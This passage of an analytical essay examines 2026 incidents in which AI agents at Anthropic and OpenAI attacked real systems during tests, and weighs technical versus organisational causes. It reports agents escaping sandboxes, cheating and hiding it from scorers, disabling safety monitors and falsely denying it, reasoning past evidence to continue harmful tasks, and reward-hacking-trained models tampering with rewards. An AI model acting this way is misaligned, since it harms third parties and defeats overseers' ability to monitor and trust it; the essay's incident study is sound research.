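Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models. The company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had worked hard that spring to secure its own systems but had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It usually reviewed only a sample of the transcripts, after the tests had finished.

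Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to detect its incidents. The office of US Representative Casar points out in a letter that an April incident went unnoticed for about three months and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic later found a January incident that its first search had missed and that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, Anthropic also withdrew its July judgement about the cause. It had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. For the new assessment, Anthropic reran its models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When the evidence made it easier to recognise that the internet was real, one model, Mythos 5,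 acknowledged more possible harm but carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic calls the first fault biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It calls the second recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test included it. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it was not authorised to do so. An internal research model, by contrast, stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

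According to the same assessment, the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Anthropic's two verdicts therefore agree on the events but emphasise different causes. The change also shows how much a classification depends on method. Investigators who relied on the models' stated reasons blamed the test setup, while experiments on the same transcripts suggested that the models were also a cause.

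Recklessness fits the 2016 account of side effects. Biased reasoning is harder to place. The closest match is distributional shift, since Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality. But a model that explains away good evidence has a different problem from one that lacks evidence. Here the 2020 method exposes a technical gap in the 2016 list, which is not the kind of gap Raji and Dobbe emphasised.

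### Sorting the causes

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports later incidents in which two agents doing internal coding work in October disabled or weakened the tools that monitor for misbehaviour, and one of them then denied it. OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring.

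| Incidents | Model conduct | Organisational conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Cheating, unauthorised cooperation, attempts to hide the cheating from the automated scorer | Unsolvable tasks, isolation that depended on a shared service, warnings without an adequate response, monitoring focused on other work |
| Anthropic, from January 2026 | Biased reasoning, harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task | Internet access left open by mistake, no stated limits on targets, one main layer of defence, detection after months |
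| OpenAI, October 2026 | Disabling or removing monitoring, a false denial | A gap in oversight that let agents start software with monitoring switched off |

Every row has entries in both columns, as each side would expect. Some causes belong in both columns. For example, if a company rewards an agent for cheating during training, the cheating is model conduct, but the company's poor quality control produced it.

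Anthropic has described this overlap in unusual detail. By spring 2026, it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn, faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Automated monitors had flagged some faulty environments earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

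Anthropic then tested whether such faults matter by training a model on 80 environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. This comparison makes the experiment better evidence than any single incident that reward hacking in training can cause wider misconduct. But it is one company's experiment in simulated settings, and Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training was the only cause of the real incidents.

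### Whether the problems get worse

The severity of the 2026 incidents supports the 2016 expectation that harm would grow with autonomy. An advertising system that games its measure of success may cost a company some revenue, whereas the agents at OpenAI compromised another company's servers.

In at least one test, however, newer models misbehaved less often. In November 2026, Anthropic published Siren, which gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Mythos 5 misused resources from outside its sandbox in 25.8% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 0.6% to 1.6% for the newest models, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026).

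This improvement calls for caution. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the newest models still looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Their reasoning mentioned a possible test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. The researchers do not know whether the newer models were careful because of their training or because they suspected a test. The results also do not show how often misuse happens in ordinary work.

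Even if the improvement is real, it does not refute the 2016 view. Anthropic had worked hard on reward hacking and on training that discourages misconduct, the sort of research Amodei and colleagues wanted. Total harm could also rise while the rate falls. A drop from 25.8% to 1.6% is roughly sixteenfold, so companies would cancel it out by running sixteen times as many agents in equally risky settings.

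### "Extremely premature"

In their 2022 paper on AI systems that do not work, Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of a highly intelligent agent "extremely premature". They argued that an AI has to work before it can be dangerous by working too well, and that these fears assume the industry can make AI carry out any clearly stated objective.

The statement was a reasonable description of the systems of 2022. The 2026 incidents also fall well short of the greatest fears. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, and OpenAI could shut its agents down once it understood what they were doing. But OpenAI's agents acted outside its control for days, only four years after the paper appeared. Because safety methods take years to develop, "extremely premature" now looks like poor advice about what to study.

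The reasoning behind the phrase is also weak because reward hacking is itself a failure to carry out the intended objective, so worrying about it does not require an industry that can make AI do whatever it is told. The agents of 2026 were also both capable and dysfunctional, since they could break into a company's servers but misunderstood how the scorer worked. Raji and colleagues were right that basic failures deserve attention, as broken tasks and a wrong setting contributed to the incidents. However, they mistakenly treated such failures as an alternative to the danger from capable agents.

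The record also suggests that stating the technical problems well was not enough. Amodei and colleagues did not claim it would be, since they expected developers to keep testing and thinking carefully about each system. OpenAI had studied reward hacking for a decade, and its report calls the problem long-standing, but having a name for it did not lead anyone to remove the unsolvable tasks or stop the test in June.

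Better management would not have been enough either. The agents at OpenAI escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw, so a manager checking for every known weakness would have missed it. More layers of defence might have contained them, but some of those layers depend on solving open technical problems. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

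### How far past failures are a guide

Suppose a researcher in 2021 had read 300 reports of AI failures and found none in which a system broke out of a test. She could have concluded, with 95% confidence, that such escapes made up less than about 1% of reported failures ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). That limit would apply only to systems like those in her sample. None of them could have planned an escape, so their record provides almost no evidence about agents that can.

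Past failures seem to be a fair guide to how more capable systems will fail, but a poor guide to how often or how badly. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated reward hacking with a hypothetical cleaning robot, and reward hacking has since appeared in a real attack. Supervision failed in similar ways at Uber, where managers rarely watched the recordings, and at OpenAI, where staff saw an alert and let the test run. But neither the 2016 examples nor the 2020 cases gave much warning of the scale of the July attack, since both concern systems that fail one at a time. OpenAI calls that attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation.

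A useful way to separate the two views would be to ask whether isolation fails independently of what the agent can do. In simplified form, the chance of an outside break-in during a test is

$$P = a \times f$$

where $a$ is the chance that the agent tries to act outside its limits and $f$ is the chance that the isolation fails when it does. In Anthropic's tests, $f$ was close to 1 for any agent, because the connection was already open. In OpenAI's test, $f$ depended on the agents' skill at finding flaws. If most future incidents resemble Anthropic's, ordinary care would prevent them, as the critics would expect. If they increasingly resemble OpenAI's, good practice that contains today's agents may not contain their successors, and the 2016 emphasis on what the agent tries to do becomes more important. Researchers could investigate this by testing successive models against the same sandbox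 and recording $a$ and $f$ separately.

Investigations could also help, but only if they look for both technical and organizational causes. Many currently look only for technical ones. METR (2026) rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and what it did to avoid detection, and both scales describe the agent. The study by Wijk and colleagues did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned remedies, so it could hardly have found that managers were at fault. The 283-case study also concentrated on the technology.

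Investigators should therefore fix the rule for coding causes before they see the cases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points to aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which covers supervision and organisational influences as well as individual operators' errors. A version for AI could require two people to code every incident separately for model conduct and for organisational conditions. They could count a factor as a cause only if removing it would probably have prevented the harm, and count flawed training environments under both headings. The totals would then exceed 100%, but readers could see how often better management alone, or a better model alone, would have prevented the harm.

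The rule would work only if investigators had much better access than they usually get. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. In late July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in and before that study appeared, METR called for companies to log incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's work, according to The Decoder. METR's agreement to investigate the Anthropic incidents gives it more access than its agreement with OpenAI. Anthropic says that METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. That should allow METR to examine both why the models carried out the break-ins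 and why nobody noticed for months.
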